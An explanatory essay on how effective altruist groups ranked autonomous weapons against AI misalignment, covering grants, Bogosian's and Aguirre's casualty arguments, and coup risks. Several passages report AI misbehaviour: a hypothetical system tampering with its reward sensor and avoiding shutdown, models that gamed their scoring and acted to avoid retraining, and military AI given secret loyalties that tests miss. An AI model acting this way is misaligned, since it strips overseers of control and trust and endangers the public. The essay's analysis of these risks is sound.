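# How effective altruists ranked lethal autonomous weapons against AI misalignment

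## Why did misalignment rank above autonomous weapons?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where their money or working time would do the most good, and then put it there. Much of their research compares whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or pandemics, before anyone picks a charity or a job, a process they call cause prioritization. Two organizations have had a large influence on the results. 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit, gives career advice and publishes a ranked list of what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker whose staff choose causes and recommend grants within them.

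From about 2016, both treated risks from advanced AI as a top priority and worried in particular about AI systems that people might be unable to control. Neither gave autonomous weapons similar priority. Their published reasons mostly concern how much is at stake if AI becomes far more capable, and how few people work on the danger. Neither seems to have published a direct comparison of the two problems, so readers have to infer the ranking from lists, essays and grants. Detailed assessments of the weapons came from elsewhere, beginning with Kyle Bogosian's 2017 and 2019 posts opposing a campaign to ban them.

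### Two different problems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Simple ones have existed for decades. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, gave the example of the automatic air defence mode on US Navy warships. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself, because people cannot react fast enough.

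AI misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. This could happen through reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky described a system that learns well enough, and has enough access to the real world, to find a shortcut. It alters the sensor that records its reward so that the reading is always at the maximum, and it avoids shutdown for as long as possible. This is a mathematically correct solution to the problem the programmers set, but plainly not what they wanted. Tests might not reveal this behavior, because a weaker system could not carry it out.

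An autonomous weapon can do great harm while working exactly as its owner intends, if the owner intends a massacre or if two such arsenals lead their owners into a war. A misaligned system is dangerous because it does not do what its owner intends, and it need not carry a weapon. It might be managing a company's software. A perfect method of alignment would therefore not remove the danger from autonomous weapons, and might make them more useful to a bad owner. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that alignment only means AI systems will not want to disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, her colleague Daniel Dewey (2017) similarly distinguished misalignment risks from "strategic" risks, which arise from how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI.

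The two problems overlap somewhat, since an army could give a misaligned system control of its weapons. But the remedy for misalignment is technical research on how AI systems acquire goals, while the remedies for autonomous weapons are mostly diplomacy, law and military practice, so it makes sense to ask which problem should get additional money and people.

### How effective altruists compare problems

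The usual method has three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Solvability, also called tractability, is how far extra effort would get. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives already. Defined carefully, the three multiply together to give the value of a little extra work:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

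The first term is scale, the second is solvability, and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel, so the product is good done per dollar.

Suppose, for example, that completely solving a problem would save a million lives, that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of it, and that the world spends $100 million a year on it. An extra $1 million would be a 1% increase, so it would solve 0.1% of the problem and save 1,000 lives. If the world already spent $1 billion a year on the same problem, the extra $1 million would be only a 0.1% increase and would save about 100 lives.

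The method can produce enormous gaps between real problems. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' assumptions in 2016 implied that work on AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in the developing world. Such numbers are too uncertain to treat as measurements. 80,000 Hours itself now calls these comparisons "very messy and uncertain" and expects its ranking to be wrong in some ways.

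Few people worked on either problem, so neglectedness alone cannot explain why autonomous weapons ranked lower. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes the risks of AI-enabled warfare as under-studied and under-funded. The scale of each problem matters more to the ranking, and estimates of it depend heavily on whom one counts.

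Many effective altruists count future generations when they compare problems. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a simplified version of the argument. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. With one generation per century, 100 million years would hold a million generations, so a problem that affects all of them could be vastly larger than one that affects only people now alive. The guide then compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it is far worse if future people count, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

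Most weapons score low on this scale. A war in which autonomous weapons killed a million people would be a horror, but it would score low unless it also made extinction, or some permanent loss of humanity's prospects, more likely. A very small chance of extinction scores high. Even if one counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation. The ranking therefore depends on the probabilities assigned to each risk, which are guesses.

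The ranking probably depends more on the belief that very powerful AI is coming soon than on concern for future generations. 80,000 Hours considers a reader who cares about neither future generations nor animals, but still expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) to arrive by 2030 and transform the world. For that reader, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top, because they threaten people alive today. If the reader also stopped expecting transformative AI, AI would stand out much less and global health might come first.

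### What 80,000 Hours ranked

80,000 Hours has treated AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2026). In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Two months later it added more AI problems to its list of top problems and replaced the separate categories with one largely unified ranking, as described in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025).

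80,000 Hours called the top problem on its website's list "Power-seeking AI systems" in June 2026 and had renamed it "Loss of control" by November. Both names refer to the worry that companies may build very powerful AI before anyone has adequate means of controlling it. If such systems have dangerous long-term goals that their makers did not want, and gather power to pursue them, humans could go extinct.

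80,000 Hours gives three other reasons besides scale. AI is advancing so quickly that the danger could arrive soon, which leaves little time to wait. AI is also likely to affect every other problem on the list. Finally, the field is small. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people in the world work on reducing AI risks, and its 80,000 Hours guide puts the number working on alignment and control at probably around 1,000.

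The 2026 list has no separate entry for autonomous weapons, and 80,000 Hours does not appear to have ranked them separately in earlier years. They come up within other problems, most naturally great power conflict, meaning war between the strongest states. "Catastrophic AI misuse" covers people who use AI to create dangerous new weapons, and "Extreme power concentration" covers small groups that use AI to seize and keep control.

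In 80,000 Hours' profile *Great power conflict* (2023), the researcher Stephen Clare writes that a future war might involve autonomous, nuclear and biological weapons at unprecedented scale. He also suggests that AI systems could control large groups of autonomous weapons, though he calls the timing unclear, and that faster fighting would leave people less time to intervene and negotiate. Beyond that, his discussion of how bad a war could become includes little separate analysis of autonomous weapons.

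Clare's estimates are as close as 80,000 Hours comes to a figure for military AI. He puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three. To estimate the chance that war causes extinction this century, he tries adding up separate dangers. He puts the risk from nuclear escalation through a major conflict at about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. He then assumes that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each contribute about as much, for a total of 0.025%. The AI figure is therefore an assumption borrowed from the nuclear figure, and it covers much more than autonomous weapons. After also weighing the record of past wars and adding the chance that a war does lasting damage without killing everyone, he estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of serious harm to the long-term future, a fortyfold range that reflects how little anyone knows.

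War could have ranked high on scale alone, but Clare marks it down on neglectedness and tractability. He estimates very roughly that 13,000 people in US government, think tanks and universities already work on the relevant issues, compared with an earlier estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI. He also guesses that lowering the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as lowering a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. Preventing conflict would reduce five risks at once, but the same effort would still achieve at most half as much, so he concludes that most people would do better to work on a specific risk directly. Clare presents this as a rough calculation that could easily be wrong, and it applies to preventing war in general. Within that field, he considers making military AI systems safer one of the more promising things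 to do, though he thinks direct work on AI, biological or nuclear risks might achieve more.

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours covered the weapons much more fully in the podcast interview with Scharre, now director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He said that most of the drones over Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not cooperate with one another. He expected a larger change over several decades, with thousands of drones coordinating their own attacks and adapting to the enemy as they fought. People could then set general instructions but could not intervene during the fighting.

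Scharre did not think that commanders wanted this. He said senior American officers generally told him that they preferred to keep people in control. But he feared that competition would push them to give up that control. If one side's machines decided badly but faster, the other side might feel that it had to match their speed. He compared the result to stock markets, where trading programs have caused crashes within moments. Exchanges can suspend trading during a crash, but nobody can suspend a war, so a "flash war" might escalate before leaders understood what was happening.

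Scharre was especially wary of automation in a nuclear crisis. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubted that an automated system would have departed from its instructions as Petrov did, though his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether current language models could reason about the stakes.

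The interview makes the two problems harder to separate. In a flash war, people lose control even though no machine has goals of its own. Every weapon may work as designed, and the catastrophe comes from how the two sides' systems interact. Such weapons could therefore cause harm on the scale that 80,000 Hours considers when ranking problems. The organization filed the episode under catastrophic AI misuse, and as of November 2026 it had no separate topic for autonomous weapons.

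### What Open Philanthropy said and funded

When Open Philanthropy first looked at the subject, in its 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it did not rank the two risks. The report discusses the loss of control of advanced AI at length, then the use of AI for weapons and social control. Risks of the second kind seemed "potentially as important" as the first and had received less analysis. Here the report drew on Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei was worried about AI that might run a country's military strategy and upset nuclear deterrence, which the report distinguishes from autonomous weapons. The report ends with questions for further study, including how large the risk from intentional misuse, for example through weaponization, is compared with the risk from misaligned AI. Open Philanthropy does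 not seem to have published an answer.

A year later Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organization, explained why AI would become a major priority. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He thought the cause was highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists, and that funders could already support useful technical research and train people for the field. The dangers he named were misuse and accidents, and by accidents he meant much of what people now call misalignment. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, but he considered the possible damage great enough to make AI a priority anyway.

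Karnofsky wrote in his essay that advances in robotics could have major implications for warfare or policing, and that Open Philanthropy was interested in such developments. But he put them among the effects of AI short of transformative AI, and held that most of the importance of the cause lay with transformative AI. He was separating AI that could change the whole course of history from AI that could not, rather than misalignment from weapons. In 2016, a drone that picks its own targets fell into the less important category, but an AI system that gave one state overwhelming military power would have belonged in the more important one, as a misuse risk.

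Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the grants on AI policy, applied the same test four years later in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He accepted that even narrow AI could do harm on the scale of the industrial revolution if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused a large nuclear war. But he doubted that his programme would focus on such a case, because philanthropic money might have little effect on it and because even a larger nuclear war might not matter much for the very long term. This is probably the closest Open Philanthropy came to giving a reason for ranking a military risk lower, though Muehlhauser was writing about nuclear command and did not extend the argument to autonomous weapons.

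Muehlhauser also explained that the programme avoided many policy goals because it was unsure whether they would help or hurt. He thought this uncertainty was common in AI policy, and gave tighter regulation and faster AI development as examples. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, so each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. Someone could make the same argument about a weapons treaty, but Muehlhauser did not.

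The programme still considers military risk. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), the organization's two leaders, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, listed three dangers that particularly concerned them: extreme misuse, loss of control, and changes so rapid that they strain institutions. The third danger included military systems that change too quickly for other countries to react, which could cause accidental escalation in a crisis.

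Some funding went to that concern from the start. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's parent organization contributed $1,186,000 to a research programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the programme's projects included research on controlling such weapons.

The clearest later examples are grants to Scharre's think tank. The first, described in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*, paid for Scharre's own work. The second paid for American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to study confidence-building measures for military AI, which Open Philanthropy explained as actions to prevent miscalculation and conflict between states. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* gives the date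 and amount of this second grant, and its *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* gives those of a much larger grant for AI policy. Good Ventures is the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's whole AI programme had made more than 320 grants worth more than $450 million by May 2025, according to its programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

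| Grant to the Center for a New American Security | Awarded | Amount | Share of $450 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre's projects on AI and security | October 2020 | $116,744 | 0.03% |
| Working group on militarized AI | September 2021 | $101,187 | 0.02% |
| AI policy and governance, over three years | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | 1.1% |

The first two grants together come to about $218,000, or 0.05 per cent of the total. Each was less than a tenth of the programme's average grant of about $1.4 million. The third was large, but its stated purpose was AI policy and governance in general, and there is no public breakdown of how much went to military questions. Other grants were relevant too. Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* records $365,361 for scenario studies at Stanford in July 2021. Open Philanthropy also gave Scharre's think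 tank $400,352 for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to warn security officials about the danger of losing control of advanced technology.

These shares are consistent with a low priority for autonomous weapons but do not prove it. The size of a grant also depends on who applies, how much they can use and what other funders are doing. Open Philanthropy described each grant's purpose but did not explain its size, and it never announced that it had considered and rejected autonomous weapons as a cause. Its staff did not all agree, and in 2024 it wrote that it had no "institutional view" on AI.

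### How the evidence on misalignment has changed

When Karnofsky made his case in 2016, he did not think the risks he described applied to the AI systems of the time. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen could point to examples of misalignment, even in fairly simple training environments. Some models had exploited flaws in how their trainers scored them, and some had behaved strategically to avoid retraining.

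The companies that build the models had also become more open about the problem. Berger and Oehlsen noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledge not understanding how their systems work internally or how to control them reliably. None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely, since the bad behaviour came from relatively limited systems. But Berger and Oehlsen expected the problem to get harder as models become more powerful and act more on their own.

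## Was Bogosian right that a ban campaign was not worth the effort?

In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. In his post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Kyle Bogosian urged readers of the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, not to support such efforts. He had served in a field artillery unit and wrote partly from that experience. He disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, but said he had formed his opinions earlier.

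In November 2019 he published a much longer post, *On AI weapons*, under the username kbog. He concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to do good than harm, though one could reasonably be neutral, so effective altruists should not spend effort opposing them. He thought anyone who still opposed them should work for an international treaty and avoid stirring up general hostility to the weapons in the West. He also argued that critics should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas, and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page lists only seven posts, two of them by Bogosian.

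Bogosian had good reasons to doubt a public campaign aimed mainly at democracies. His claim that the weapons would probably save lives is weaker, because it applies best to wars in which both sides automate, and it leaves out rare disasters.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes?

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody would be responsible when a machine kills someone. Bogosian replied by describing an artillery strike. An officer asks for fire, an observer passes on the request, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. None of them works out whether the killing is right. If innocent people die, the army often blames a commander whose procedures were bad. With an autonomous weapon, it could likewise punish the commander who used it in the wrong place, the technicians who missed a fault or the company that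 built it badly.

A commenter named Tommaso doubted that anyone would face punishment, citing the International Criminal Court's poor record and the lack of major trials over Agent Orange in Vietnam or cluster bombs in Laos. Bogosian answered that these were failures of accountability in wars without autonomous weapons, and that a critic had to show that the weapons would make matters worse. That seems right. The weapons might do so through automation bias, for example, which is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Bogosian accepted that this was a real problem but expected it to shrink as soldiers got used to the machines.

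### Would fewer dead soldiers mean more wars?

Leaders might start more wars if they had no soldiers to lose, and those wars would still kill civilians. Bogosian noted that the same reasoning would count against body armour. It would also count against remotely controlled vehicles, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone might not help much.

His main reply was to calculate how much more frequent wars would have to become for total deaths to rise. Let *c* be the civilian casualty ratio, the share of a war's deaths that are civilian. If automation removes all soldier deaths and leaves civilian deaths per war unchanged, each war kills only *c* times as many people as before, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1/*c* times as frequent. Bogosian used a ratio of 50%, in line with Eckhardt's 1989 study of wars over several centuries. At that ratio, wars would have to become more than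 twice as frequent, and at 75%, more than 1.33 times as frequent. He thought even the smaller increase unlikely, because a government with no soldiers at risk would still fear for its own civilians.

Bogosian had been less confident two years earlier. In 2017 he used a model from his undergraduate paper, in which governments weigh the expected costs and benefits of a war. In that model, robots raised total casualties only if governments minded losing soldiers more than losing machines by over a third of the total cost of war. He thought robots might or might not raise casualties.

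To check the 50% figure, Bogosian collected estimates for recent wars. Civilians made up 0.3% of the dead in the Falklands and roughly 80% in Kosovo. Tommaso objected that large wars should count for more than small ones. Bogosian replied that the Iran–Iraq War would then swamp the others, that estimates for it vary widely, and that without it civilians would still be a minority of the dead. Weighting by size helps his argument. Added together, with midpoints where he gives a range, his figures put the civilian share at about 29% without the Iran–Iraq War, and at 16% with it if that war killed 900,000 soldiers and 100,000 civilians.

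Counting indirect deaths can greatly raise the civilian share of war deaths. In the 1991 Gulf War, fighting killed 105,000 to 125,000 soldiers and at most 26,000 civilians, but damage to public health in Iraq may have raised civilian deaths to several hundred thousand. If the true number was 300,000, civilians were about 72% of the dead. Bogosian also found a newspaper report of a 10-to-1 ratio of civilian to military deaths for the later 20th century, but could not trace the Red Cross study behind it.

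| Deaths counted | Civilian share | Deaths rise if wars become more frequent by a factor above |
|---|---|---|
| Recent wars combined, with Iran–Iraq | 16% | 6.1 |
| Recent wars combined, without Iran–Iraq | 29% | 3.4 |
| Working figure | 50% | 2.0 |
| Gulf War, with 300,000 civilian deaths | 72% | 1.4 |
| Higher figure | 75% | 1.33 |
| Untraced 10-to-1 ratio | 91% | 1.1 |

Bogosian accepted that civilians might bear most of the harm of modern war on this wider count. But he wanted the alternatives counted the same way, since sanctions and frozen conflicts also kill civilians. His request was fair, though nobody in the thread attempted the comparison. Until someone does, the break-even point could be almost anywhere in the table.

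The formula also assumes that automation saves the soldiers on both sides, but in many wars only one side could afford it. By Bogosian's figures, the Iraq War killed about 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians. If the coalition had sent only machines, it would have prevented 4,800 of those 139,800 deaths, or 3.4%. The number of such wars would then have to rise by only about 3.6%, rather than double, to cancel out the lives saved.

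Bogosian did not apply his formula to interventions like this one. He agreed that the worry made more sense there but was not sure that fewer interventions would be better. He thought that operations to stabilize a country after an invasion did good at least half the time, and noted that America's withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 had helped the Islamic State to grow. Tommaso answered that the group might never have established itself if nobody had destabilized Iraq. Their dispute is about Western foreign policy and cannot be settled with casualty ratios.

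Civilian deaths per war might also change. Bogosian thought that fear of casualties did little to stop invasions but limited long campaigns against insurgents. If he was right, automation could make those campaigns longer and deadlier for civilians. A 20% rise in civilian deaths per war would lower the break-even point at a 50% ratio from 2 to 1.67.

### Would armies adopt only weapons that spare civilians?

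Bogosian expected machines to be about as careful with civilians as soldiers are, and eventually more careful. He reasoned that an army will not buy a weapon that shoots its own troops, and that a machine that can tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones should be able to tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. Machines would also be free of anger and fatigue, and a government could set their rules centrally.

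But an army can protect its own troops without solving the harder problem of recognizing civilians. Troops can carry transmitters that identify them, while civilians generally cannot. An army can also put a weapon where it expects only enemies. According to The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, the SGR-A1 sentry gun in Korea's demilitarized zone has an automatic mode that tracks people and kills anyone who does not clearly surrender. Such a gun might be useful to an army even if it could not recognize a lost civilian.

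Bogosian's most concrete evidence came from Phalanx, an automatic air defence gun for warships. He counted two accidental deaths caused by Phalanx and estimated how many sailors would have died if people had operated the guns instead. Missiles, a suicide bombing and collisions had killed 71 of about 1,000 crew on four American ships equipped with Phalanx. Replacing their nine Phalanx guns with eighteen manual ones would have added 36 sailors, about 2.5 of whom would have died at the same rate. By this estimate, Phalanx caused about half a death fewer than manual guns would have. One more accidental death would have reversed the result, and a gun that defends ships against missiles is a poor guide to how a weapon would behave in a town.

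A commenter on the 2017 post raised a more difficult objection, that automation might make small errors rarer but large ones more likely, as happened with trading programs in the 2010 stock-market crash. The commenter imagined a military version in which American and Chinese weapons start a war by mistake and 100 million people die before it stops. To prevent this, the commenter argued, a person should have to approve every decision to kill.

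Bogosian replied that human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and that armies would not want machines that made them much more often. A war on that scale would require machines to command whole theatres of operations, which he thought was a long way off. Armies automate slowly. Tank crews, for example, had shrunk only from six to four since the Second World War. He also doubted that anyone could define human approval precisely, since it might mean a decision about every shot or just a commander's ordinary order to fire.

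None of these replies addresses errors too rare for an army to see before it buys the weapon. Suppose that automation prevents 1,000 accidental deaths every decade but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per decade of a war that kills 100 million people. The added risk would kill an expected 10,000 people per decade, ten times as many as automation saves. Yet for centuries the army would probably see only the lives saved. These numbers are invented, but they show why an army's willingness to adopt a weapon is weak evidence that it is safe overall.

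By 2019 Bogosian accepted that autonomous weapons would probably make escalation worse. He was somewhat reassured because a country can accept money for a lost machine more easily than for a dead soldier, and because an enemy that reacts instantly is riskier to attack by surprise. The first point is plausible for a clash between unmanned ships, but less comforting once the machines have killed people.

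### What did he say about misalignment?

Bogosian thought that an arms race in military AI would probably raise the risk of misaligned artificial general intelligence, but he also expected some effects that would lower it. Weapons makers have to test their products to unusually high standards, and their methods might spread to other AI systems. He made a similar point in a 2020 exchange with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. He also cited a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which developers race more safely when they do not know how advanced their rivals are, so military secrecy might even help. Because universities and technology companies did the leading research, he considered military demand a small part of the pressure to develop AI faster.

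Lee Sharkey, commenting on the 2017 post, doubted the benefit to safety because armies racing to outdo each other might neglect the testing that Bogosian was counting on. Bogosian said that competition over any weapon has this effect. That may be true, but it undermines his hope that military work would set a good example for the rest of AI.

His other argument was that an AI far more capable than any human would not need to take over existing weapons, because it could manipulate people, break into computers or build its own robots. This is persuasive for an extremely capable system, but a less capable misaligned system might gain much more from an existing army.

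For effective altruists who rank misalignment first, the arms race could matter more than all the casualty estimates. If it raised the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, the expected death toll would be 80,000, even without counting future generations. Bogosian did not estimate this effect. But a campaign helps only if it slows the race, and he believed that arms control works only for weapons that states do not consider vital to their security. His concession about misalignment therefore weakens his claim that the weapons are probably good more than it weakens his advice against campaigning.

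### The cost of campaigning in democracies

Bogosian also thought that a campaign could do harm. Most of the pressure fell on companies and researchers in democracies. Google left Project Maven, which supplied targeting data to the American military, after its employees protested. A group of 57 scientists called for a boycott of a South Korean university over its military AI research. He feared that such pressure would weaken the United States and its allies against Russia and China, for instance in a conflict over Taiwan, and so give Russia and China less reason to agree to a treaty. He made an exception for careful diplomacy towards an international moratorium.

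The mechanism is plausible, but Bogosian offered only a few examples and did not show that the protests had weakened any Western army for long. He acknowledged that people fully supervised the strikes Maven supported, so Google's employees were not protesting against an autonomous weapon. His argument also requires a campaign strong enough to slow down the democracies but too weak to win a treaty, which could easily happen to a movement that draws its support from Western engineers. The argument is a good reason to prefer diplomacy to public alarm, as his second conclusion recommends. To show that diplomacy was not worth the effort either, he would have needed to estimate its chance of success and the resources it would need, and he did neither.

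### Who would control the weapons at home?

The worry behind his third conclusion appears in the comments on the 2017 post. Geoffrey Miller asked readers to imagine a leader who loses an election but still commands an "invincible robot army". Human soldiers and bodyguards would refuse to defend the leader and would escort them out of office, but robots might remove the bodyguards instead. Sharkey feared that governments with such weapons would no longer need the consent of the people they ruled. Another commenter cited Erica Chenoweth's research on civil resistance, in which protest movements succeed partly by persuading members of the regime to change sides, which would be much harder with robots.

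Bogosian was not very worried at the time. He replied that governments already outgun rebels and control most protests without lethal force. He also expected that machines able to do everything soldiers do would have general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass too. Someone pointed out that many narrow machines might do the job together without any of them having a moral compass. Bogosian conceded that an army of generally intelligent robots would free a leader from worrying about soldiers' loyalty, but he called this "too far out and speculative" to plan around.

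In 2019 Bogosian took the problem more seriously. Soldiers had recently helped revolutions in Sudan and Armenia by breaking with their governments, and the police and army in Bolivia had made President Evo Morales step down. Obedient machines could remove that check. He still saw only weak reasons to think that revolutions would become harder overall. For example, an automatic air defence gun cannot guard a palace against a crowd, as the crew it replaces could. He added that many uprisings make things worse. He was most concerned about a small chance of very severe autocracy.

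A commenter argued that decent governments face fewer violent revolts than tyrannical ones, so they would gain less from weapons that suppress revolts. Bogosian agreed that democracies would be less likely to use the weapons on their own citizens, and that bad regimes would therefore get more than their share of any added stability. This strengthens his third conclusion and weakens his first.

The fullest account of the danger came six years later in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the same observation, that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could insist on weapons that put his orders above the law. A developer could build in a secret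 loyalty that tests do not detect. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over many weapons at once. A small group could build its own force in secret. The plotters would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units stayed out of the way. All four routes depend on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers.

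Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration*, which describes an automated military coup as one of several routes to such concentration. Others involve a company that grows richer than the rest of the world combined, or AI advisers that quietly mislead the public. 80,000 Hours considers the problem one of the most pressing in the world. As of September 2025, it knew of only a few dozen people working on it and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It therefore came to share Bogosian's view that the issue was important and neglected, though it was assessing a much wider problem than autonomous weapons.

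The suggested remedies are also broader. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to obey the law, auditing it for secret loyalties and sharing access to the best systems, but its list has no separate measure for weapons. A shorter 80,000 Hours profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, does recommend that military AI be made to refuse to attack civilians and to require several independent authorizations before taking extreme action.

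Bogosian had proposed something similar in 2019, a rule that autonomous weapons must always refuse to target their own country's people. But a ruler who controls the software might remove the rule, and robots could surround a parliament without firing at anyone. Forethought therefore recommends dividing up control as well, so that no person commands enough military AI for a coup and no single company supplies all of it.

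## Does the risk of a wider war make autonomous weapons a priority?

Bogosian's casualty estimates mostly left out rare disasters. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave such disasters much more weight in a November 2020 post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. The institute had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt people, in 2017. Aguirre had a "strong impression" that parts of effective altruism doubted the issue mattered, though he had not seen anyone make the case in writing. He read Bogosian's two posts only after finishing his own, and the two men then argued in the comments.

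Aguirre gave three reasons to care about autonomous weapons. Governing them would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence, some of them could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb at low cost, and an arms race in them could set off a war between great powers. The last reason is the strongest. If the weapons change the chance of nuclear war even slightly, the effect could outweigh all the soldiers' lives they save. But nobody knows how large the change is, and events since 2020 have weakened the argument about practice.

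### What Aguirre wanted to ban

The institute did not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Aguirre would start by banning those designed to kill people, which he thought were easy to abuse and gave major powers little military advantage. He would generally allow automatic defences against missiles and other unmanned objects, and weapons that do not injure anyone. Negotiators would settle the cases in between, such as weapons meant for use against tanks. States could agree on rules for the weapons that stayed legal, covering sales, human control and how to trace an attack to its source.

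One of Bogosian's objections was that a total ban on autonomous weapons would lose a chance to learn how to build such systems safely. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone was calling for a total ban, so armies would have plenty of other systems to practise on.

They disagreed more deeply about public campaigning. Aguirre believed that states would not agree to give up the weapons until people came to see them as shameful. Bogosian answered that a campaign confined to English-speaking countries would amount to unilateral disarmament. He added that a state must be willing to build a weapon itself if it wants to bargain others out of building it.

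### How automation might widen a war

An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but when they fight other machines, the enemy can exploit anything predictable about them. Aguirre expected armies to respond by making their weapons faster and harder to predict, which could lead to the kind of flash war that Scharre described.

He also expected the weapons to make assassination, terrorism and strikes on other countries easier, and to erode the lead that the major powers have built over decades.

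Bogosian doubted much of this. He thought that governments go to war over national interests and that more precise weapons would not make them fight much more often. He repeated that clashes might be less likely to grow if the first losses were machines. He also thought the case against the weapons contradicted itself, because leaders would have little reason to think the weapons safe to use if they made escalation more likely.

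Aguirre answered that the attacker would risk less money and fewer lives, and that the victim might not know whom to blame. Bogosian pointed out that such a victim may also hold back from retaliating. That is a fair point, but there is no real contradiction, because a leader can correctly judge that a strike puts none of their own soldiers at risk and still be wrong about how the other side will respond.

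### The war calculation

Aguirre set out the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose that people fight a war in which N of them die, and that the war has a probability Pn of escalating into a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + Pn × M. If machines do the fighting instead, the N soldiers survive, but the probability of escalation changes to Py, and the expected number of deaths becomes Py × M. Automation therefore adds

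(Py − Pn)M − N

expected deaths. Aguirre's post has (Py − Pn)(M − N), which a commenter corrected. The slip matters, because under the mistaken version automation costs lives whenever it raises the risk at all. Under the corrected one, it has to raise the risk enough to outweigh the soldiers it saves.

Aguirre assumed that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year, and cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one over the next few decades. He supposed that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for instance from 10% to 11%. At the low end, this adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a war that kills a billion people, or 500,000 expected deaths. At the high end, it adds two percentage points to the chance of a war that kills 7 billion, or 140 million expected deaths, which Aguirre rounded up to 150 million.

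Bogosian replied with an estimate of the lives that automation might save. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over 30 years. His suggested middle values for a nuclear war were a 10% chance of it happening and 4 billion deaths. The table shows how far autonomous weapons could raise the chance of nuclear war before they cancelled out the lives saved.

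| Case | Deaths in a nuclear war | Chance without the weapons | Deaths added by a 10% relative increase | Relative increase that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 billion | 0.5% | 500,000 | 13% |
| Middle | 4 billion | 10% | 40 million | 0.16% |
| High | 7 billion | 20% | 140 million | 0.05% |

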